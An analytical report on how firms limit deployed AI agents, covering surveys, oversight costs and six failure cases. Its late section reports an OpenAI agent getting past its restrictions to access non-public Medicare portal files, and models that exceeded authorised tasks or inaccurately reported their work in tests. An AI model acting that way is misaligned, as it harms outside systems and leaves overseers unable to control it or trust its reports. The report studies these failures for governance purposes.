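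Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with a working agent and surveyed people who build agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026). The survey drew 306 responses, 86 of which described a system in production or in a pilot. The main survey results use only those 86, and most questions have fewer answers because respondents could skip any question.

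Of 60 agent systems, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Pan and colleagues found respondents through a conference on agents, a meetup, an online course and their own professional networks, so the sample was not random. Even with a random sample of 60, the true value of the first figure could be anywhere from about 56% to 79%.

The interviews suggest that developers choose to keep agents this limited. Sixteen of the 20 teams fixed the sequence of tasks in advance, and Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations deliberately give up capability to gain control. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of those agents diagnoses faults in computer systems and writes a report for an engineer, who decides what to do. Three teams kept the agent in a sandbox, a separate environment where its mistakes cannot affect live systems.

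Only one team let its agent explore without a set plan. The agent worked in a sandbox, and software tested its code before the code went any further. The team gave the agent more autonomy but less agency, which is the substitution that Safin and Balta describe. Counting steps doesn't capture this substitution, because an agent can do more damage in one step with a payment tool than in a hundred steps in a sandbox.

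Scope limits did not always hold. One team gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but found that the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

Teams gave several reasons for capping the number of steps: difficult problems, unpredictable planning and slow responses. The last has little to do with errors. Capping the calls to a model so that users don't have to wait limits the agent without protecting anyone.

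Of 66 respondents, 80% said they built their agent to increase productivity, and only 12% to reduce risk. These answers concern the purpose of the agent, so they are not evidence about why it has limits. Pan and colleagues add that productivity is easier to measure, while a reduction in risk takes a long time to show up.

### Which reason the interviews support

The developers' main worry was reliability. When Pan and colleagues asked respondents to rank five kinds of challenge, 11 of 29 put "core technical performance" first, five put compliance and user trust first, and one put transparency and governance first. The top category also includes speed and scalability, so the ranking alone doesn't show that reliability was the main worry. Most respondents who gave their role were technical staff, and a bank's compliance officer might have ranked the challenges differently.

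Pan and colleagues define reliability as the probability that a system runs without failure for a given period in a given environment. By that definition, a team can make an agent more reliable by narrowing its environment, without changing the model. They use this to explain why agents reach production even though reliability remains their developers' biggest problem. The explanation is close to the continuity claim, because it treats limits as making an agent fit to deploy. But failures can also hurt people, so a team that wants fewer of them may be trying either to protect people or to keep the agent in use.

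The interview closest to a regulated decision is about an agent that helps clinicians get a health insurer's approval for treatment. The agent looks up the patient's coverage, assesses whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. A second model scores the confidence of each response. Experts check the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the others. The team learns of some mistakes only later, through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

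Both claims fit this design. A mistake can delay a patient's treatment, and an agent that makes many mistakes will lose its users. The random sample is the best sign that the team cares about harm, because it can uncover confident errors that nobody has complained about. Still, a team that cared only about keeping its customers might take the same sample to find problems before customers did.

None of the listed interview cases is a bank's agent for lending, payments or fraud, even though finance and banking accounted for 44% of 69 surveyed systems (a system could belong to several fields) and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo helped to fund and write the study. The finding that teams trade capability for control therefore comes mostly from software, business services and science, where a supervisor cannot usually order a firm to stop.

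A comparison with experimental systems gives the continuity claim some support. When Pan and colleagues added prototypes, research systems and retired agents to the analysis, they found more agents that run for tens of steps or have no step limit. Teams may add limits to an agent to get it into production, or agents that need a lot of freedom may never reach production. Either would make limits a condition of use. But developers may instead choose easier tasks for production, which take fewer steps.

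### How many firms use agents, and how they say they limit them

According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 52% of 352 financial firms were active with agents between October 2025 and January 2026, with 29% piloting them and 23% at the stages the survey calls "scaling" or "transforming". Cambridge Judge Business School's summary, *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), describes the 52% as "experimenting", which fits the pilots better than the rest.

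The sample contained more fintechs (financial firms built around new technology) than traditional institutions, and fintechs were more likely to be active with agents, at 57% compared with 45%. More than a third of the firms had fewer than 50 employees, and firms interested in AI were probably more willing to answer. The 52% is therefore not an estimate for the whole sector, and especially not for large banks.

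*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people in all industries, conducted for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. At organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Limits have evidently not kept agents out of large companies, although they may have slowed adoption.

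Two KPMG surveys covered the limits themselves. In the last quarter of 2025, KPMG found that 60% of respondents restricted agents from accessing sensitive data without human oversight, and nearly half used human checks in high-risk workflows. Cybersecurity Dive describes another KPMG survey, in which 43% had identified high-risk uses where agents could not act autonomously, and nearly 60% planned to have employees validate every agent output.

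In KPMG (2026), 52% of respondents said their top safeguard for the next six to twelve months was having a person validate outputs without overseeing every action. This is weaker than approval at tier T2. An officer who checks a finished loan file may notice a wrong income, but she can't stop an email the agent has already sent to the applicant.

| Survey | Who answered | Who was behind it, and what they sell |
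|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Mostly engineers who build agents | University and company researchers; donors include Amazon, Google, IBM and SAP, which sell AI or computing services |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | Managers, executives and technology leads at 203 fintechs and 149 traditional firms | A university centre with UK government support; neither is an AI supplier |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people at all levels of organisations in 97 countries | McKinsey, which advises on AI and builds agents for clients |
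| KPMG, last quarter of 2025 | 130 business leaders | KPMG, which sells audit, tax and advisory services, including advice on AI |

In its commentary on the first quarter of 2026, KPMG comes close to saying that limits keep agents in use. It argues that trust, control and accountability help firms expand their use of agents and are not barriers to it. As evidence, it cites a sharp rise in the number of firms that require people to validate agents' outputs. This shows that firms are adding validation as they expand, but not that firms with more validation expanded faster or kept their agents longer.

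Tinkoff and colleagues similarly list human review among the "practices that sustain deployment". They compared 92 "high performers" with 1,429 other respondents. High performers attribute at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit to AI and report significant value from it. They were more likely to have worked out when a person needs to check a model's output, but they were also more likely to have redesigned their workflows and to spend heavily on AI, so the comparison cannot show what human review contributed. The definition of a high performer includes no measure of harm, so a company that treats its customers badly could still qualify.

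### What human oversight costs

The main objection to approval limits is that human review is expensive. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites McKinsey's estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running cost of a banking customer-service agent. The executive argues that banks can lose the efficiency automation was meant to bring if they require approval too broadly.

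The estimate, from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), covers only variable costs, which rise with the amount of work the agent does. Payment for tokens accounts for another 20% to 25% of these costs. The estimate leaves out the fixed costs of cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey does not say how many banks the estimate is based on or how it measured their costs.

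Oversight can also be affordable when it makes up a large share of the total cost, if that total is small. In McKinsey's illustration of opening a bank account, the total cost per customer falls from between $50 and $150 to between $10 and $30. The lower range includes the cost of two to four teams of people who oversee five to seven agents. If the illustration is realistic, the bank can pay for considerable oversight and still save most of the original cost.

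Suppose a bank spends $100,000 a year on an agent's variable costs, including $70,000 to $75,000 on oversight. If it halves the number of reviews and the cost per review doesn't change, it saves $35,000 to $37,500. Halving the price of tokens would save only $10,000 to $12,500. But a sensible bank would drop the easiest reviews first, and those are often the cheapest. If half the reviews take one minute and half take five, dropping the short ones saves a sixth of the oversight cost, or about $12,000.

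The saving is a smaller share of the agent's total cost. In McKinsey's example, a conversational agent costs $10,000 to $15,000 a year to onboard 2,500 customers and $15,000 to $20,000 to onboard 5,000, so the extra 2,500 add about $5,000. If the first 2,500 have the same variable cost, and the customer-service percentages also apply to this agent, halving the reviews would save about $1,800, or 12% to 19% of the total cost of onboarding 2,500 customers.

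The same figures allow a rough test of the objection. McKinsey expects experts to review 10% to 20% of onboarding runs. For 2,500 customers, that is 250 to 500 reviews at about $7 to $15 each. Reviewing every run at the same price would add between $6 and $14 per customer. A bank could afford this for one agent if automation saved it $40 or more per customer. But if it reviewed every run of all five to seven agents in the account-opening example, it would spend an extra $28 to $95 per customer, which could use up most or all of the total saving of about $40 to $120.

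This calculation combines estimates for different tasks, so the amounts are rough. It still shows how the objection can apply to full review but not to oversight in general. The review rule would also require the bank to count the errors that the extra reviews prevent.

Banks can apply scope limits and human review selectively. The Business Times article suggests that a person should judge cases of suspected fraud, rejected loans and large transfers to new counterparties, but that this may not be needed for an agent that assembles documents within tight permissions. The health-insurance team that Pan and colleagues interviewed already works in a similar way.

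Most of the cost of a scope limit is fixed. Suppose a bank pays $20,000 for software that blocks payments to unlisted accounts, and a human check costs $2 per payment. Before maintenance, the software becomes cheaper than human checks after 10,000 payments. The accounting firm EY lists both such guardrails and human oversight among the costs of governing agents. The limit also blocks some useful work, so employees still have to pay legitimate suppliers who aren't on the list.

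Selective review may also be expensive. McKinsey's customer-service estimate may assume that people check only a minority of runs, as McKinsey expects for onboarding. If so, oversight is the largest variable cost even under selective review. A bank could cut this cost further by making each check quicker, provided that officers still caught the errors.

Keeping the evidence for a limit up to date costs money as well. McKinsey reports that agents in production often need adjustments every couple of days. Some of these adjustments could force a retest under Hsu and colleagues' invalidation rules. Changing the model can also break a working agent, so one team in Pan and colleagues' study had to keep an old model running alongside newer ones.

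### Abandoned agents and unapproved tools

There are few good figures on how often firms withdraw agents because of the cost of approval, and the available cost surveys don't measure this. About 20% of Tinkoff and colleagues' respondents, and 24% of those at financial institutions, said operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI, but only about one in ten reported this for agents specifically. These costs include tokens and computing, and a company that limits its use of an agent may still keep it.

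Cost constraints may be a sign of success. High performers were about three times as likely as other respondents to say that costs had constrained their use of coding agents, perhaps because they used the agents more. McKinsey's *Is that AI agent worth it?* reports that 93% of respondents to another survey had exceeded their AI budgets. This does not show that anyone shut down an agent, or that human review caused the overspending.

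McKinsey describes companies that reversed course. *One year of agentic AI*, which draws on more than 50 projects the firm led, says some companies are rehiring people where agents have failed. *The AI-powered bank* describes a pattern in which companies replace customer-service staff too quickly, service quality collapses, and they return to human-led support. In these accounts, companies retreated because the agents or the service failed, not because approvals cost too much. That fits the continuity claim better than it fits the objection, but a few accounts from consultants cannot establish how often companies retreat for either reason.

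Some withdrawals would also be good decisions. The same McKinsey article on agent projects warns that agents may add more complexity and uncertainty than value to tightly governed, predictable work such as investor onboarding. A bank that replaced such an agent with a fixed workflow would count as abandoning it, though customers might get better service. A useful abandonment rate would therefore have to distinguish between agents that failed, those that cost too much to supervise, and those that a simpler program replaced.

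Forecasts are a poor substitute for such a count. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year. In 2026, only 14% reported that it had. Predictions of what share of their agents firms will cancel and the KPMG respondents' plans to validate every output deserve similar caution.

Tight limits might also lead employees to use unapproved tools. Employees have a motive to do so, since 80% of Tinkoff and colleagues' respondents said that AI had made them more productive. If the official agent is slow or cannot do a task, a loan officer might paste an applicant's payslip into a public chatbot. The bank would then have no control over what the chatbot could access and no record of what it did. Scope limits can cause this problem as easily as approval limits, because employees whose agent lacks a useful tool have a reason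 to find another. This weakens the reply that scope limits are an alternative with few drawbacks.

A count of employees who use unapproved AI tools would not show that limits on the approved ones were the cause. Some may have started before their employer offered any AI tool, and others may prefer a product they use at home. A bank could test whether limits matter by loosening them on its official agent for some teams and comparing those teams' unapproved use with that of other teams. Network logs would be better evidence than a questionnaire, because employees may not admit to breaking the rules.

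### Why firms' own accounts are weak evidence

Many companies know too little about their own costs and benefits to judge whether a limit is worthwhile, so a manager who says that oversight is too expensive may be guessing. According to KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), only 26% of organisations can see in real time what it costs them to run AI at scale. In the Cambridge survey, 55% of financial firms found the value of AI difficult to measure, rising to 76% of large institutions.

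Companies can also report a check without knowing whether it works. Of 31 deployed systems in Pan and colleagues' survey, 74% relied on people to evaluate the agent's work. A bank whose officers spend three seconds on each approval could report the same check as one whose officers compare every figure with the payslip.

The concerns firms report are an unreliable guide to what they do. In the Cambridge survey, 55% of financial firms named the loss of human oversight as a risk of AI, yet about two-thirds did not monitor their AI for bias or unfair discrimination. Some of them may use AI only for internal work, where bias matters less. But a lender that doesn't check for wrongful rejections cannot know whether its limits protect applicants, even if its managers sincerely say that is the purpose.

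Firms and regulators also disagree about who should answer for mistakes. In the Cambridge centre's survey, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated firm, compared with 18% of firms. Firms most often preferred to decide case by case. A firm that expects somebody else to bear part of the loss has less reason to pay for review, and its managers are unlikely to say so in a survey.

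Pan and colleagues' main results omit retired agents, so they cannot show whether tighter limits make an agent last longer. Their questionnaire did let respondents describe a retired system, and a later survey could ask why each one was retired and what limits it had. The team is also pursuing direct audits of deployed systems, which could check whether an agent that is reported to stop after ten steps does so, and whether the person who takes over ever changes anything.

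## Cases of failure and what happened to the system afterwards

Surveys of working agents leave out systems that failed. Regulators, inquiries and courts have investigated some of those failures, so the six cases below can be compared by which limit existed, how it failed or why it was missing, who was harmed, and whether the system stayed in use. The four older cases involved no language model, so they are better evidence about limits and institutions than about the mistakes agents make.

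### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, an automated system at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. The system was built to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. While trying to fill 212 small customer orders, it traded more than 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

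The error began during a routine update, when a technician copied new code to only seven of Knight's eight servers. The eighth still held a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused an old switch, which turned that function on. The function had originally stopped once an order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the shares and never retested the rest, so the function kept sending orders. No second technician checked the update, and Knight had no written rule requiring it.

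Knight did have limits. One capped the price of an order, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. Another was a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained positions accumulated, but no software connected it to the order system, so nothing happened when the account exceeded it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, or roughly $2.5 million a second. An automatic cut-off at $2 million might have stopped the error almost at once, but it might also have occasionally interrupted legitimate trading, because the account temporarily held several kinds of position.

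Senior staff also saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits, raised no alarm and fell behind when volume was high. Before the opening, Knight's software had sent staff 97 emails that referred to the fault, of a kind they did not usually read. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so technicians tried to fix the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to make the same error. Anyone who proposes that a person monitor an agent and step in when needed has to explain how that person would stop it.

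The SEC had already adopted a rule to address this danger, its market-access rule, in November 2010. Under the rule, a broker with direct access to an exchange may trade only if it has *pre-trade limits*, which are controls that block orders before they reach the market if they look erroneous or would take the firm past a preset capital threshold. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The SEC's stated aims are to protect the broker's own finances, other market participants and the stability of the financial system, so the rule fits both the claim that limits reduce harm and the claim that they keep the agents in use.

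Knight nevertheless traded for about a year under the rule without adequate controls. In its first review, the firm mainly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but nobody considered what would happen if the order system itself malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule, a weaker statement than the rule requires, though the SEC found that the wording was an accident. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without asking whether others needed better limits. A bank that lists its agent's approval steps without testing them is in a similar position.

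Knight bore most of the harm. Some other traders got worse or better prices than they would have otherwise. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. That was under 3% of what Knight had already lost. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

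The automated system stayed in use after Knight merged with a rival, GETCO, in July 2013. Investors had rescued the firm with $400 million within days of the failure. In its order that October, the SEC still listed the order router among the primary systems Knight used.

### Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet, and she suffered serious injuries. Cruise later said the car had classified the collision as a side impact instead of a frontal one.

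The car was pulling over to get out of traffic. This was the fallback in the terms of Hsu and colleagues' top tier, where software has to reach a safe state by itself, and it caused part of the injury. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape but dangerous if the software hasn't detected that somebody is under the car.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already told Cruise in August to halve its fleet, after a collision with an emergency vehicle injured a passenger, according to The Robot Report. Halving the fleet should prevent about half the collisions, but it didn't change how a car behaved after one.

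The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the collision, with no set end date (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Times of San Diego reported that the department judged the vehicles unsafe for public operation based on their performance and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. In the suspension order, the DMV said that Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover at a meeting on 3 October and that this omission made it harder to evaluate the vehicles' safety.

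Cruise disputed part of this. The company and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with another California regulator. By the 3 October meetings, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian. Quinn Emanuel concluded that staff had played, or tried to play, the full video for officials. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. Journalists got a version of the video that stopped just before the taxi hit her.

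The investigators found no intent to deceive and blamed failed leadership, poor coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). But they worked for Cruise and GM, interviewed no regulators, and could not establish which video the DMV had seen. Stanford CIS (2024) also noted that they were still reviewing documents when they published. Cruise later admitted, under a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay $500,000.

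The timing suggests that lost trust mattered a lot in the DMV's decision to suspend Cruise's permits. The DMV let Cruise's cars keep running for three weeks after the collision and met with the company three more times before it acted. Waymo, which needed permits from the same department, went on carrying passengers in the same city, so the DMV had not lost faith in driverless taxis generally. But a Cruise car had dragged an injured woman along the street, and the department might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had told it everything the next morning.

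The two causes are also hard to separate in principle. A regulator judges a driverless car largely from what the company reports, so once it doubts the reports, it can no longer tell how safe the car is. Cruise corrected the software through a recall, but that did not give regulators a reason to believe its next report.

Before California suspended Cruise, its chief executive had said the company was on course for $1 billion in revenue (Fortune, 2024). The suspension applied only in California, but within days Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere to "earn public trust" (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). It brought some cars back in 2024 with safety drivers. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. These reasons were commercial, but Cruise had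 spent the previous year mostly off the road while its main competitor grew.

### Robodebt

In the scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded money from people it believed it had overpaid in welfare benefits. Software compared the income people had reported with their tax records. If the two did not match and the person supplied no further details, the software spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the average. The software followed a fixed workflow and did not choose its own steps, so it was not an agent.

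Averaging income produces false debts. Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in six months of work, then claims benefits for the next 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income. Her income averaged over 26 fortnights is A$500 a fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (an invented rule, simpler than the real one), the software will calculate that she was overpaid A$200 a fortnight and bill her for A$2,600 she does not owe.

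Government officers had previously investigated mismatches themselves and could ask an employer when somebody had worked. The scheme removed most of this work and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. The old checks had also limited the number of letters the agency sent, which rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. Officers had sometimes used averages too, so human involvement did not guarantee that a debt was lawful, but an officer who saw the student's payslips would have noticed that they covered only half the year.

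The law also limited the scheme. A royal commission found in July 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that debts based on averages would not be consistent with the legislation. In 2017 a member of the appeals tribunal decided in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not use them.

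The scheme ended because of a court case. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for one woman's debt, and it stopped raising debts from averages alone. When the court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, the judge said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation if the court approved.

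Newspapers began reporting wrong debts around the end of 2016, so the scheme continued for nearly three years after its central fault became public.

### Cigna's claim reviews

In Robodebt, the government removed a human check, while the US health insurer Cigna is accused of keeping one in name only. Cigna's PxDx system compares the procedure on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which the insurer covers that procedure. If they do not match, the system marks the claim for rejection and a Cigna doctor signs off on the rejection.

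In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal company records, that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former employees said the doctors signed claims in batches without opening the patients' files.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool and not artificial intelligence, that it speeds up payment for routine procedures, and that the reviews take place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of them. The last point is fair, but a patient whose claim Cigna rejects may still have to pay the bill.

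Patients sued Cigna in California that July. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to go ahead. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations in the complaint are true and decides whether the conduct they describe would break the law, so the ruling is not a finding that Cigna's doctors failed to read the files.

If the reporting is accurate, the case is the clearest real example of nominal approval keeping a system in use. Cigna had used PxDx for more than a decade. Many states require a doctor to decide whether care is medically necessary, and the signatures let the company say that a doctor had done so. Doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim could hardly have prevented mistakes, and the experiments on reviewers give no reason to expect otherwise.

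How much harm this did is less clear. If nearly all the rejections were correct under the patients' policies, a careful reading would have changed few of them. Independent doctors would need to read a random sample of the rejected claims to find out. Counting successful appeals would not be enough, because many people pay a bill of a few hundred dollars rather than dispute it. The sign-off also turned out to be a risk for Cigna, because the records that showed a doctor had approved each rejection also showed how quickly, and reporters used them as evidence against the company.

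### OpenAI's own agents in 2026

Two cases from 2026 do involve language-model agents, which OpenAI was testing or preparing to release. No bank, hospital or public agency had deployed them, so nobody had authorised them under the rules of a regulated sector.

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending accessed non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models had taken "actions we did not intend" while looking for answers.

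According to OpenAI's own findings, there was no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the evidence so far showed no broader compromise of the network, while the government continued to investigate. The known harm is therefore the damage to a government system's security and the work of repairing the system.

OpenAI did not detect the breach when it happened, and Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not detect it before OpenAI reported it. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs, but the company did not email the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and Services Australia took more than a day to notice it. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days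 after the email arrived. Albanese objected to OpenAI's delay and asked why the government's systems had missed the breach.

Services Australia had no agent of its own to limit in this case. Scope limits and approvals protect an organisation only against its own agents, so it still needs ordinary security on every system that outsiders can reach, in case another company has left its agent too free.

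OpenAI kept developing its agents under a tighter limit. After several incidents in which its agents entered other organisations' systems, the company briefly paused training of its most capable models. It resumed once it had cut off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This scope limit served safety, because a model with no connection can't enter anyone's portal, and it also let OpenAI go back to work. In Australia, the breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and it strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law that it plans to introduce in 2027.

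In the second case, OpenAI said on 28 September that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point, and that safety always involves a trade-off.

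Weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported in *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch announcement for the previous version, that the model never went beyond its authorised target in a related test with very hard or impossible tasks. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had gone beyond its target in 48% of cases when tested without its production safeguards. GPT-6.1 may have failed different tests, so the results do not necessarily conflict. They still support retesting an agent after each update, even if the previous version had no failures.

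On 17 November, about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company recommends it for a user's "hardest projects" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by the commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. Poor reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. The quoted results compare the new model with GPT-6, so they do not show whether it does better than GPT-6.1. This weakness matters particularly to an officer who approves an agent's work from the agent's own summary.

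### Does a system end because of the harm it did?

| Case | Limit | What went wrong | Who suffered | What happened to the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | $2 million account limit and a price cap | No software linked the account limit to the orders | Mainly Knight, which lost over $460 million | Stayed in use; the firm needed a rescue and then merged |
| Cruise | Halved fleet; automatic pullover | The pullover dragged a pedestrian | One person, seriously injured | Lost its California permits after 22 days; GM ended funding in December 2024 |
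| Robodebt | Officers' checks; the law on debts | The government removed most checks and went ahead despite legal advice | About 433,000 people | Ended in November 2019, when the government conceded in court |
| Cigna | A doctor's sign-off | Doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each claim | Any patients with wrongly rejected claims; number unknown | Cigna defended it; part of a lawsuit went ahead in March 2025 |
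| Medicare portal | Restrictions on an internal agent | The agent got past them, and nobody noticed for weeks | No known patient; a public agency's security | Training resumed without internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's own standard for release | Nothing: the model failed the tests and OpenAI held it back | Nobody known | Shelved; a successor came out seven weeks later |

The size of the harm is a poor predictor of what happened to the system afterwards. Cruise lost its permits three weeks after its car injured one person. Robodebt wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people and continued for years. Knight's error cost more than $10 million a minute, and the firm kept the system that caused it, though most of the harm fell on the firm itself and it could correct the fault.

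Visibility explains some of the difference. A video of a car dragging a pedestrian is easy to understand, while a wrongly rejected claim for a few hundred dollars looks to the patient like a private dispute with an insurer. But visibility was not enough to end Robodebt, which was notorious from early 2017.

The outcome seems to depend more on whether somebody outside the organisation had the power to stop the system and a reason to use it. The DMV could suspend a permit in one day. The government itself ran Robodebt, so there was no licence to withdraw, and the people who received the debts had to go to court. OpenAI needed no Australian permit to run its agent, so the government could protest and start work on a new law but could not suspend anything. Trust affects how an authority uses a power it already has. Cruise's omissions gave the DMV a second reason to act and made it harder for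 the company to argue that the cars were safe.

Under the review rule, a firm that cares only about keeping its system in use neglects errors that nobody notices. Robodebt suggests that such a firm may also neglect well-known errors if nobody can shut the system down. The scheme's errors were widely publicized, but its managers had no pressing reason to bring back the checks until a court was about to rule.

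Another possible explanation is that authorities treat bodily harm more severely than financial loss. Cruise's car injured a pedestrian, while Knight's error cost money, most of it Knight's own. The six cases also come from different countries, industries and decades, and with so few of them, several explanations will fit equally well.

### Why known failures cannot give a rate

Case reports are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because they record only some failures and do not count the systems that could have failed. The serious failure of Knight's order system in 2012, for example, does not show how many brokers had similar systems, how many of those systems lacked an automatic cut-off, or how many brokers had smaller errors and told no one.

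News reports of failures can mislead, as this invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 banks each run a payments agent, and half the agents have a software cap on payments. Each year, ten agents in each half malfunction and try to send a very large sum. Where there is a cap, it blocks nine of the ten payments. Newspapers then report the 11 payments that went through, one of them at a bank with a cap.

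Now suppose that only 550 banks run such agents, that 50 of them have a cap, and that the cap is useless. At the same malfunction rate of 2%, one of the capped agents and ten of the others will send out the money. Newspapers again report 11 disasters, one of them at a bank with a cap. Someone who reads only these reports cannot tell whether the cap stops 90% of disasters or none.

Case reports also leave out limits that worked. In the first version of the example, the cap prevented nine disasters, and each left at most a line in a log. Nobody opens an inquiry when a loan officer notices a wrong income and rejects the change, and it doesn't make the news when a company quietly narrows an agent's permissions before launch. The public record therefore consists largely of limits that failed or were missing, which can make limits look less effective than they are. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra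 is an exception that became public because OpenAI announced it.

A bank could recover part of the missing record from its own logs by counting the actions its limits blocked. That count would overstate the harm prevented, because some blocked payments were legitimate and others would have bounced or been noticed within the hour, so staff would have to follow up a random sample. If the software blocked 2,000 payments in a year, and 30 of a sample of 200 turned out to be errors that nothing else would have caught, the limit prevented about 300 wrong payments. It may also have delayed as many as 1,700 legitimate payments, some of them to suppliers waiting for their money.
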